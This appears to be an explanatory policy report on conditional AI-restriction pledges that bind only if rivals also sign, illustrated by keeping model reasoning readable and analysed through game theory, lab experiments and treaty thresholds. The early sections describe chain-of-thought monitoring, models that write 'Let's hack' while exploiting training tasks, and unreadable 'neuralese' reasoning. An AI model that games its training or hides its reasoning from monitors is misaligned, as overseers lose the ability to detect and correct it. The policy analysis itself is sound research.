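# Conditional commitments to restrict AI that take effect only when rivals also commit

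## What a conditional commitment is and what problem it addresses

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a restriction if, and only if, stated others accept it too. In AI policy, the idea is a response to competition. A company or state that restricts its own AI development is held back immediately. If its rivals carry on as before, it may fall behind, and the most capable systems may end up with whoever took the least care. In principle, a promise that binds its maker only when it also binds the rivals removes that risk.

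Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability, has models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Its staff check that text for signs of cheating or deception, usually with the help of other AI systems. Its engineers then find a design that does more of the reasoning internally, in a form nobody can read, and gets the same results from a smaller, cheaper model. The developer would rather keep the readable design, but it has to assume that a rival will find the new one too and could use it to undercut the developer's prices or overtake its models.

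### Readable and unreadable reasoning

A model's chain of thought is its written reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this need to the Transformer, the design that underlies nearly all frontier models. Information inside a Transformer runs from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which people can mostly understand because models learn language from human writing.

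That is not a guarantee. A model can do easy tasks without writing any notes, and even on a hard task the notes may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere. Still, Korbak and colleagues could point to models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also uses the word to cover what an overseer can learn from a system's actions and outputs, but the narrower sense is the relevant one here. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that chain of thought was the most informative monitoring signal available. It also concluded that watching actions alone provides a minimum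 level of oversight but is not sufficient.

Neuralese is reasoning that a model passes on internally as numerical vectors instead of words, so people can't read it. In 2025 it was mostly a research topic. In September 2026 the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. By Hashim's reading, that would mean Astra still writes down much of its reasoning, though Pachocki did not deny the recurrence. Some safety researchers objected partly because of the precedent, as they wanted a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. According to Constantin (2026),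 in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki himself warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

A legibility rule is a restriction that keeps an AI system's reasoning or plans in a form people can read and check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends two mild ones. It advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps until other ways of looking inside models give similar insight. Both recommendations begin with "All else equal", a condition that no longer holds once a competitor is gaining from an unreadable design. The brief also lists commercial pressure among the things that could end people's ability to read AI reasoning.

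Ordinary progress, as well as competition, is making models harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives this as one of several reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. A promise among rivals can stop the losses that come from design choices, but it does little about those that come from models getting smarter unless the rivals also agree to slow down.

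### Temptation and fear

Whether a conditional promise helps depends on why each developer would hold out. Suppose there are only two of them.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by switching to the unreadable design, whatever the other does. Switching wins the lead if the other side keeps its AI's reasoning readable, and avoids falling behind if the other side has already switched. So both switch, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

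In an assurance problem, each developer would keep the readable design if it were sure the other would too, because it does not want a lead that requires running a powerful system nobody can check. It switches only because it fears that the other will switch.

The two situations look alike from outside. *The Information*'s report about Astra would fit either, and so would the standard description of a race to the bottom on safety, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes: all would gain from cooperating, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect". That belief may rest on temptation or on fear, and the remedy differs. A developer that is afraid mostly needs a credible sign that the others will hold back. If it is tempted instead, it has reason to sign, wait for the others to comply and then cheat, so the promise needs to be backed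 by inspection and some penalty.

Press coverage tends to assume that each lab would be tempted to keep going even if its rivals stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does this in its headline, though the article also reports that US labs and policymakers fear slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. Some company statements sound more like an assurance problem. For example, Lawfare quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying it expects it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that planned to cheat could make them too, in the hope of persuading its rivals to stop.

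Whether a developer would accept a restriction if others did may also depend on the restriction. A developer could be willing to give up a design that saves it a little computing power, but refuse to give up one that doubles what its models can do. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, examines how governments and companies might protect readable reasoning. In a post announcing that work, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three wrote that the feasibility of coordination depends on how large the efficiency gains from neuralese turn out to be, and that they were less sure than at the start that such policies were a clear win.

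### The parts of a conditional commitment

Any conditional commitment has five parts: the restriction, the group, the trigger, the check and the terms of release. Here is an invented pledge that contains all of them:

> Our company will not build models that send reasoning from later layers back to earlier ones except as readable text. This promise binds us from the day all five companies on the attached list have signed it. An outside assessor will inspect every signatory's model designs each quarter. If the assessor finds a breach and the company responsible does not repair it within sixty days, the other signatories are no longer bound by this promise.

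The restriction is what a signatory gives up, and its wording affects which designs are allowed. A looped design of the kind *The Information* described would break this pledge, but it might be allowed under a pledge that instead capped the depth of computation between written notes.

The group is the set of parties whose conduct counts. A company that has signed is a signatory, and one that has not is an outsider. An outsider whose signature the pledge requires is a holdout. The participation threshold is the number, share or list of parties that must sign before the restriction binds. Here it is the whole list of five companies, so any of them can be a holdout. A sixth company that is not on the list can build what it likes while the five remain bound, so the pledge has the wrong group if it leaves out the company they fear most.

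The trigger is the event that puts the restriction into effect, in this case the fifth signature. No company is bound before then. Some triggers are much harder to observe than a signature. If the pledge had taken effect only when all five companies "have stopped" using neuralese, each would first have needed to find out whether the other four had stopped.

A company cannot see inside a rival's models, so the pledge has to specify who will check them on its behalf and how often. The terms of release then set out what happens if a check finds cheating. Without them, a signatory that learned a rival was cheating would have to break its own pledge or keep losing ground to that rival.

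### Three kinds

The simplest conditional commitment is a restriction that starts when others join. It usually takes the form of an assurance contract, or threshold pledge, which binds signatories only once a set number of parties, or certain named parties, have signed. Individual researchers can sign such pledges as well as companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have researchers promise to step away from work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across all frontier labs made the same promise. It is based on a guess that many researchers are concerned about the technology but feel powerless to change its course alone. Early signers give up little, since no one stops work until the threshold is met. But a pledge that falls just short of its threshold produces no restraint.

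A graded restriction avoids that cliff because its strictness depends on what others do. A developer might promise to keep reasoning readable in every model if all four of its main rivals do the same, but only in models that work without close human supervision if just two of them do. One holdout can then weaken the restriction but not block it. However, a graded restriction is much harder to check. Someone has to keep measuring how far each rival has gone, not just whether a threshold has been crossed, and the rivals will argue about the measurements.

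The remaining kind is a restriction already in force, with an escape clause that lets it lapse if others do not match it. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the ideas behind several companies' safety policies, gave a sample clause that lets a developer drop its commitments once a rival that does not follow them is about to overtake its models. Unlike with a threshold pledge, the restriction applies by default. But somebody has to go first and bear the burden until the clause applies, and in Karnofsky's sample no rival has promised anything. The developer also has to judge how close a competitor is, which it can rarely know and has an interest in overestimating.

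One document can combine these. The invented pledge above starts when others join and lapses if one of them cheats.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have made many promises that depend on what a model can do rather than on whether rivals also commit, so they are not conditional commitments in this sense. Karnofsky's primer is mainly about these promises, which he calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. His example is a model that can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI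 and Anthropic had all published detailed frameworks of this kind by the time he wrote.

An if-then commitment depends on a fact about the developer's own model, which the developer tests for in-house. The duty is the same whether its rivals are careful or reckless. This makes the promise easier to apply, since no one else has to sign first, but it does not solve the competitive problem. Karnofsky warned that incomplete enforcement could put responsible actors at a disadvantage in a race, and offered the escape clause as a partial remedy. An if-then commitment with an escape clause restricts the developer once its model has certain capabilities, but may lift the restriction depending on what rivals do.

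Some schemes are borderline cases. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how frontier developers could all pause when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability triggers the pause, as in an if-then commitment, but the restriction applies to the whole group. The scheme is a conditional commitment only if each developer's duty to pause depends on the others pausing too.

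Zach Stein-Perlman, whose site AI Lab Watch lists AI companies' commitments, recommends two separate kinds of conditional commitment. The first depends on warning signs of danger, and he suggests it because labs disagree about the risks. The second is for actions that would be good if every frontier lab took them but "costly and ineffective" for one lab to take alone. He says a lab should commit to these actions if it gets assurance that all other frontier labs will take them too, and should explain how it could get that assurance. A lab could easily leave out the explanation, but it would then be promising very little.

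Readable reasoning fits Stein-Perlman's description only in part. Keeping it may have drawbacks for a developer, but it helps even if no other developer does the same. A company that can read its models' reasoning can catch them misbehaving, as OpenAI did while training one, whatever its competitors do. This protects less if a rival with unreadable models later takes the lead, because the most dangerous systems would then be unreadable. So a developer has some reason to keep its models' reasoning readable without a promise from anyone else, and a conditional pledge could do harm if it became an excuse to wait. Stein-Perlman's general rule is that a lab that has identified a good action should take it and say publicly that it is doing so.

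## How a threshold pledge changes the incentives

Suppose there are three frontier developers and a rule that would make each of them keep its models' reasoning readable. Every developer that adopts the rule gives all three, itself included, a safety benefit worth 3. It also pays a cost of 4, because the readable design is more expensive to run. These are invented numbers, but they have the property that makes the problem hard: the rule costs an adopter more than it gets back from its own restraint (3) and less than it gets back if all three show restraint (9). One developer's results look like this:

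| | Neither rival adopts | One rival adopts | Both rivals adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Developer refuses | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Refusing is better by 1 in every column. A developer that adopts alone gains 3 and loses 4, which leaves it at −1. If both rivals adopt, it gets 6 by refusing, whereas adopting gains it 9 and loses it 4, which leaves 5. So nobody adopts unconditionally and all three get 0, although each would get 5 if all adopted. An unconditional promise by one of them would not help, since it only moves the other two from the first column to the second, where refusing is still better.

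Safety is a public good here, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes two reasons people fail to provide such goods, fear and temptation. In its example, a town on a flood plain needs a dike six feet high. Residents fear helping while the others stay home, because a lower dike won't hold the river and the helper loses 100 in wasted effort. They are also tempted to stay home if the others build the dike, because a resident then gets 950 by staying home and 900 by helping.

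Now the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. Nobody risks wasting effort any more, but staying home still leaves a person with 950 rather than 900 if enough others turn up. The mayor then changes the rule so that work will start only if everyone in town agrees to help. Now if anyone stays home, the dike isn't built and the town floods.

### A pledge that needs every signature

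The mayor's stricter rule is an assurance contract whose threshold is everyone. The developers' version would be a pledge that takes effect only if all three sign.

If both rivals sign, a developer gets 5 by signing too. If either rival refuses, the pledge has no force, every developer goes back to doing what suits it, and all of them get 0. Refusing yields 0 whatever the rivals do. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and in one case it is better by 5. The tempting 6 is no longer on offer, because a developer that refuses also releases its rivals. (It could still get 6 by signing and then breaking the rule in secret, so the argument assumes that signatures really bind.)

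Two developers can't gain by leaving the pledge together either. The best they could do without the third is to adopt the rule between themselves, which would give them 2 each. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that if every member of a group gains when all contribute, no subgroup can make all its members better off by leaving an all-or-nothing pledge.

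Signing never leaves a developer worse off, but that is a weak reason to sign. A developer that expects both rivals to refuse gets 0 whether it signs or not, so it has no reason to sign. If all three think like this, nobody signs, and none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. Economists call this an equilibrium. Everybody signing is also an equilibrium, and so is each of the three cases in which one developer signs and the other two don't. The rule takes effect in only one of these five equilibria. For a group of 25, Tabarrok counted over 33 million equilibria.

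A small cost of signing makes the pledge more likely to fail. Suppose success is worth 5 to a developer, and signing costs it 0.5 because it has to pay lawyers and explain itself to investors. Signing is then worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance that both rivals sign is above 10%. If it treats their decisions as independent, each needs about a 32% chance of signing, which isn't demanding. But if the pledge required ten signatures, the developer would need to think each of its nine rivals had at least a 77% chance of signing. Developers that doubt the others will sign therefore stay out, and the pledge fails as they expected.

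Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, gave a reason to expect a better outcome from threshold funding, in which a collector funds a project if offers cover its cost and refunds everyone if they don't. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay the whole 1 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman then ruled out offers that can never do better than some alternative and can do worse. This excludes offers above 0.6. Each neighbour can therefore expect the other to offer no more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 is bound to fail and there is no point in making it. With these offers removed, and small mistakes in the rest allowed for, the light gets built in every remaining equilibrium.

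By the same reasoning, all three developers should sign. If a developer thinks there is even a tiny chance that its rivals will sign, it has something to gain by signing and nothing to lose, provided that signing has no drawbacks of its own. The streetlight result also requires each neighbour to know what the light is worth to the other, which Bagnoli and Lipman call "a very strong assumption".

### Two signatures out of three

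If a pledge takes effect only when every developer signs, any one of them can block it. Suppose the rule's burden on one developer were 10 instead of 4. That developer would be worse off by 1 even if all three adopted the rule, so it would refuse to sign. The other two would then go without the rule, even though they would benefit from adopting it by themselves. The obvious fix is to lower the threshold so that the pledge binds its signatories as soon as any two have signed.

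| | Neither rival signs | One rival signs | Both rivals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signatures needed: developer signs | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Three signatures needed: developer refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two signatures needed: developer signs | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Two signatures needed: developer refuses | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When two developers sign, each gets 2 and the outsider gets 6. Neither signatory wants to leave, because that would void the pledge and reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. The outsider doesn't want to join, because it would drop from 6 to 5. Full membership is no longer stable, because any one of the three could gain 1 by withdrawing while the other two stayed bound. With only two signatories, the three developers together get 10, instead of the 15 they would get if all signed.

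They would also have to settle which of them stays out. All three want to, so each may wait for the other two to sign. If they decide independently, signing and refusing have the same expected payoff when each developer has an 80% chance of signing. The pledge then comes into force about 90% of the time, and each developer's expected payoff is 3.84, compared with 5 from a unanimous pledge that succeeds. Bolle, an economist at the European University Viadrina, similarly concluded that when the parties to a threshold project randomise in this way and all gain from the project, requiring everyone to contribute is better for them than any lower threshold, even if the project could go ahead with fewer contributions.

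A developer is pivotal if its signature decides whether the pledge takes effect. A pivotal developer can get the benefits of the rule only by accepting the restrictions itself. In Tabarrok's account, this makes a public good like a private one, which people get only if they pay. A developer whose signature isn't needed benefits whether or not it signs. So if K signatures are enough, and K signatories gain by going ahead, exactly K developers will sign and the rest will free-ride. Lowering the threshold by one signature lets the pledge survive one more refusal, but it also encourages one more developer to refuse.

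This applies to developers that are tempted to hold out. For one that is only afraid, holding out while two rivals adopt might be worth 4 instead of 6. It would then prefer to join, which is worth 5, so a threshold of two brings in all three. How low the organisers can safely set the threshold therefore depends on whether temptation or fear keeps the developers from adopting.

A sharp threshold also has an advantage over a graded restriction, which Bagnoli and Lipman showed by adding another streetlight. Two neighbours each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so both are worth building. But if the neighbours have offered 2.3 between them, at least one has offered more than 1. That neighbour can take back 1 and lose only the second light, worth 0.7. To prevent this, a small withdrawal has to cause a large loss. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore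 proposed collecting money in rounds, first for one light and then for the next, and stopping when a round falls short. A graded restriction on AI might likewise work better as a series of separate pledges, each with its own threshold, than as a sliding scale that lets every developer loosen its restrictions a little.

### Paying signatories when a pledge fails

Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to prevent the outcome in which nobody signs. An organiser promises every signatory a bonus if the threshold is not reached. With a bonus of 1 added to the pledge that needs all three developers, signing yields 5 if both rivals sign and 1 otherwise, while refusing still yields 0. Each developer does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. All three therefore sign, the rule comes into force, and the organiser never pays. Tabarrok compares this to a bank deposit guarantee,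 which can prevent a run without ever paying out.

The bonus can be small because it has to exceed only the cost of signing, which might be just legal fees, and not the cost of following the rule. But it does not prevent free riding. If the pledge takes effect once two of three developers sign, a lone signatory would collect the bonus, so the pledge no longer fails for lack of interest, but the third developer is still better off not signing.

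Paying signers a bonus when the pledge misses its threshold can also attract developers who oppose the rule. Suppose the rule costs each developer 10, so that universal adoption would leave each with a net loss of 1. With a threshold of three and a bonus of 1, two developers sign, the third refuses, and the two collect the bonus even though none of the three wants the rule. Tabarrok's analysis gives the same result for any group, with one fewer than the threshold number signing when the rule would leave members worse off. A signature on such a contract is therefore poor evidence that a company favours the rule.

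In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur pays the bonus if the contract fails, and builds the public good and charges the signatories for it if the contract succeeds. A pledge among AI developers has no such entrepreneur, but a foundation, a government or one of the developers could put up the money. Suppose the developer that most wants the rule offers each of the other two a bonus of 1 if they sign and the pledge still fails. Both now do better by signing. The developer that made the offer then signs too, because signing yields 5, while refusing would mean paying out 2. If it has judged its rivals correctly, it pays no bonuses. However, payments between competitors in return for a joint restriction would raise more antitrust concern than a grant from a foundation.

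Offering a refund bonus could also signal to the developers that the pledge is likely to succeed. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses, because they run less risk of having to pay them, and that investors can read an offer as a sign of quality. A sponsor who had sounded out the developers in private would be in a similar position. There is a limit to how large the bonus should be. In the theory and experiments in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), where each person's bonus is proportional to what they offer to contribute, the guarantee of success holds as long as the total bonus does not exceed the net value of the good. With all three developers on board, that value would be 15.

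All this is less certain when developers don't know how much the rule is worth to each other. Tabarrok worked out a case in which each person's valuation is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. A profit-seeking organiser then does best by requiring about half the group to sign (two out of three, for instance), and the contract fails half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this uncertainty as the main reason such contracts won't raise much money, since it is usually hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. Frontier developers are few and easy to list, but how much each would lose by keeping its models readable is a commercial secret.

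### What conditional promises can achieve in theory

The three-developer pledge is a simple case of a much more general idea. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked what two players could achieve if each could hand its decision, before the game began, to a device that responded to the other player's device. A device might be a contract, an agent or a computer program. They proved that every two-player game with finitely many moves has a set of such devices under which any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided it is possible in the game (perhaps with the help of a lottery) and gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against a hostile opponent. Either player can decline to commit and just play the game.

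One example is a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do it, they settle. They don't need to trust each other or deal with each other repeatedly, because if one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, the other's lawyer will fight too.

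The proof depends on what the promises are conditional on. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If two players each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both refuse. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment device respond to the other device instead of to the other player's conduct. AI pledges can also be circular. If three developers each promise to give up unreadable reasoning once the others have, they can all keep using it indefinitely without breaking their promises. A pledge conditional on signatures to a common text avoids this problem because the list of signatures determines who is bound.

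Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem for two players and remark that the same technique works for more, if those who punish a defector can coordinate. In the three-developer example, the technique would make 5 for everyone an equilibrium, but also 2, 2 and 6, and nothing for anyone. The theorem therefore shows how much commitments could achieve but doesn't predict that they will achieve it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players would need a good deal of coordination to settle on one of so many equilibria, but suggest that talking beforehand would often be enough, as it is when a buyer and a seller agree on which contract to sign.

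The theorem also assumes that each commitment device is fully visible to the other and binding on its owner. The divorce example would fail if a client could secretly tell a flexible lawyer to fight. Kalai and colleagues leave open what partly observable devices can achieve, and cite earlier work on hidden instructions to agents that has mixed results. Real pledges are less visible and less binding, since a signature is easy to see but compliance isn't, and companies can break contracts if they are willing to bear the consequences.

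When players have private information, conditional commitments can produce only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know, according to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). An agreement that let a developer win an exemption by exaggerating the cost of readable reasoning would fail that test. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes adding devices that disclose private information only if set conditions are met, and proves that under certain circumstances these allow full cooperation without a mediator. The three developers could do the equivalent by each agreeing to reveal its own cost measurements if the other two revealed theirs.

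### Experiments with threshold pledges

Economists have tested several of these mechanisms on people playing for small amounts of money. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reported experiments with 280 undergraduates at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, with two projects open at a time. Every project was worth far more to its group than it cost, but each student knew only their own value for it, which was between 20 and 100. Students could watch the pledges come in, and everyone got their money back if a project missed its target.

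With refunds alone, the groups funded only 74 of 170 projects (43.5%), and failed projects fell well short of the target, by 86 on average. When the experimenters added a bonus of 20% of each pledge, payable on failure, the groups funded 133 of 220 (60.5%). When the bonus applied only to pledges from the first minute, they funded 154 of 230 (67.0%), though the difference between the two bonus schemes could be chance. Failed projects also came closer to the target with either bonus. So people do hold back in practice because others are holding back, and paying pledgers when a project fails makes this less common.

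The timing of pledges also mattered. Without bonuses, projects that started slowly did not recover, and students were less likely to contribute late if others had not contributed early. Cason and colleagues interpret this as conditional cooperation, with students taking a slow start as a sign of free riding. When a bonus was available throughout, students waited and then rushed to pledge in the last few seconds, sometimes too late. Restricting the bonus to early pledges prevented much of this delay and cost less. An organiser of an AI pledge might therefore want to reserve any reward for the first companies to sign.

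The developers' decision is closer to a yes-or-no choice than to choosing an amount of money. In a newer experiment, each participant owned an asset and decided whether to sell it to a buyer who needed several of them. Holdouts could earn more than sellers, just as a developer that stays out does better than the two that sign when two signatures out of three are enough. According to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), by the second half of the sessions a bonus for sellers when the deal fell through had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as without it. That effect is larger than the three-developer example would suggest, since a bonus of 1 there would raise each developer's chance of signing only from 80% to 81% if they were already randomising. The bonus would matter more if they were stuck with nobody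 signing.

Some evidence suggests that refunding contributions after a missed threshold makes little difference. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) used a game in which contributions brought some return below the threshold and a higher return above it. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly compared with no refunds. Keeping a model's reasoning readable resembles this game in one respect, because a developer benefits from being able to check its own models even if no rival follows. Making that commitment conditional may therefore add less than it would for a restriction that is useless alone.

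Another design, the binary conditional contribution mechanism, lets each participant choose how many others must contribute before they will. It then puts into effect the largest set of contributions that meets everyone's conditions. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested it at Heidelberg University with 195 participants in fixed groups of five, over 20 rounds. Each participant had 10 points per round to keep or invest, and investing them gave 6 points to every member of the group. As with the developers, investing left the individual worse off but the group better off. If all five said "I will if four others will", all five invested. If three said "if two others will", one said "if four others will" and one refused outright, only the first three invested.

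Groups using this mechanism contributed significantly more than groups whose members simply chose whether to invest, mainly in the last ten rounds. This was true both when everyone benefited equally and when each member had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project.

The mechanism has many bad equilibria, but groups can leave them without any member taking a risk. Suppose three members are investing and two are not. Either outsider can safely change its message to "if four others will", because this commits it only if all five take part, in which case it earns more than before. Once both outsiders have done so, everyone invests. A single remaining outsider has no reason to make this change, because it earns more by staying out. The theory therefore predicts that groups settle at full participation or one short of it. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution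 Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, report that all the stable outcomes in the experiment fitted this prediction. Three developers could use the mechanism by filing their own conditions with a registrar instead of bargaining over a common threshold, though one of them might still end up outside.

Gürdal and colleagues came closest to testing the unanimous pledge. Participants could send the message that they would contribute a fixed amount if every other member sent the same message, and nothing otherwise. When the pledge was for an efficient amount, almost all groups used it and kept cooperation high. When the available pledges allowed only inefficient outcomes, far fewer people used them and cooperation fell. This is encouraging evidence that small groups will choose a worthwhile rule, and it suggests that weakening a pledge to attract more signatures may reduce the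 number who sign.

### From students to rival companies

In some respects, these experiments carry over fairly well to an AI pledge. The groups had five or ten members, which is about as many companies as a frontier pledge would have to cover. The participants were students who didn't know each other and couldn't negotiate. Companies can negotiate for months before signing, within the limits of competition law, so they should find it easier to coordinate than the students did.

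The participants had many rounds in which to learn. The advantage of the conditional mechanism appeared mostly after ten rounds, and Tabarrok's figures for the bonus come from the second half of the sessions. Companies may get only one or two attempts at a pledge, and a failed attempt could make the next one harder. The stakes were also tiny. The Purdue students earned an average of $26.25 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Field tests are closer to real decisions, but they have involved donations rather than restraint. For example, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* combined laboratory experiments with a pilot field experiment on raising money from individuals to pay farmers to manage their land differently.

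A more serious gap is that the computer enforced the pledges. A student who pledged 30 dollars to a successful project could not then keep the money. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether people will sign a commitment, but almost none about whether they will comply with it.

The participants also weren't rivals, since a student lost nothing when another did well. An AI developer may care less about its absolute position than about who is ahead. A unanimous pledge deals with part of this, because no developer can pull ahead by being the only one to refuse. But the developers may not start level. Suppose one of the three is trailing and thinks an unreadable design would give it a chance to overtake the others, which it values at 6. Universal adoption is worth only 5 to it, so it refuses. No bonus for failure, however large, would persuade it to sign, because the organiser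 pays that bonus only to signers, and if the other two have already signed, this developer's signature makes the pledge succeed. It would need a reward of more than 1 for joining a pledge that succeeds, which the other two could afford to pay because they gain 5 each.

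## Who has to sign: the record of treaties with participation thresholds

The organisers of a pledge can pay a reluctant developer to sign, or they can set the threshold so that the pledge takes effect without that developer. Governments have faced the same choice when drafting treaties. A high threshold protects signatories from having to comply while important rivals are not bound, but it gives every required party a veto. A low threshold lets the treaty take effect sooner, but outsiders can then benefit from the signatories' restraint or exploit it.

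Treaties differ from company pledges, partly because governments usually sign first and accept the obligation only later, when they ratify, which may take a vote in parliament. But the treaty record shows what happens when the parties are rivals with a lot at stake, which experiments on students can't show.

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Time from adoption to effect | Who stayed outside the main obligation |
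|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three named states | 2 months | France and China |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months | Eventually, almost nobody |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Nine of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions | 7 years | The United States; developing countries had no targets |
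| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 11 months | Few, but each country sets its own target |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Any 50 states | 3½ years | Every nuclear-armed state |

### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these are the states that had research or power reactors when governments negotiated the treaty. By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. Among the holdouts, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and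 Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed.

The ninth is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, notes that Russia gave America's failure to ratify as its reason. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

A named list also gives every party on it the same veto, regardless of how much its conduct matters. Egypt has no nuclear weapons, but it can block the treaty as effectively as the United States can. The IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements*, from the UN's scientific panel on climate change, points out that a new signature has no effect while at least one more is missing, so each of the nine holdouts can reasonably feel that its decision makes no difference.

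Despite this failure, nuclear tests have become rare. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty doesn't fully explain the decline, since the main nuclear powers had already declared their own moratoriums. This restraint could also end, as the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. While waiting for the treaty to take effect, its organisation built a worldwide system for detecting explosions. The organisers of an AI pledge could likewise start inspections among willing companies before the last one signs, which would give a company that is nervous about signing some evidence about its rivals.

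The earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, needed only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to take effect. It came into force about two months after they signed it. France and China stayed out, and in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, China exploded its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. The three original parties kept to the treaty anyway. They were far ahead of China and could still test underground, so they gave up fairly little by complying.

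A low threshold can also allow a treaty to take effect without the states it most needs to restrict. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required ratification by any 50 states, and none of the first 50 to ratify it had nuclear weapons.

### Counting emissions instead of names

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. According to the United Nations treaty record, it needed 55 parties to take effect, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Its drafters avoided naming any state that had to join. The 55-party requirement was easy to meet because developing countries counted towards it and had no emissions targets.

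The second half was harder to meet. The United States accounted for 36% of the group's emissions and Russia for 17%, according to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper. At first neither had a veto, since the others had 64% without the United States and 83% without Russia. When President Bush withdrew US support in 2001, Russia gained a veto that nobody had planned, because only 47% would remain if it stayed out too. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russia's ratification as having become vital.

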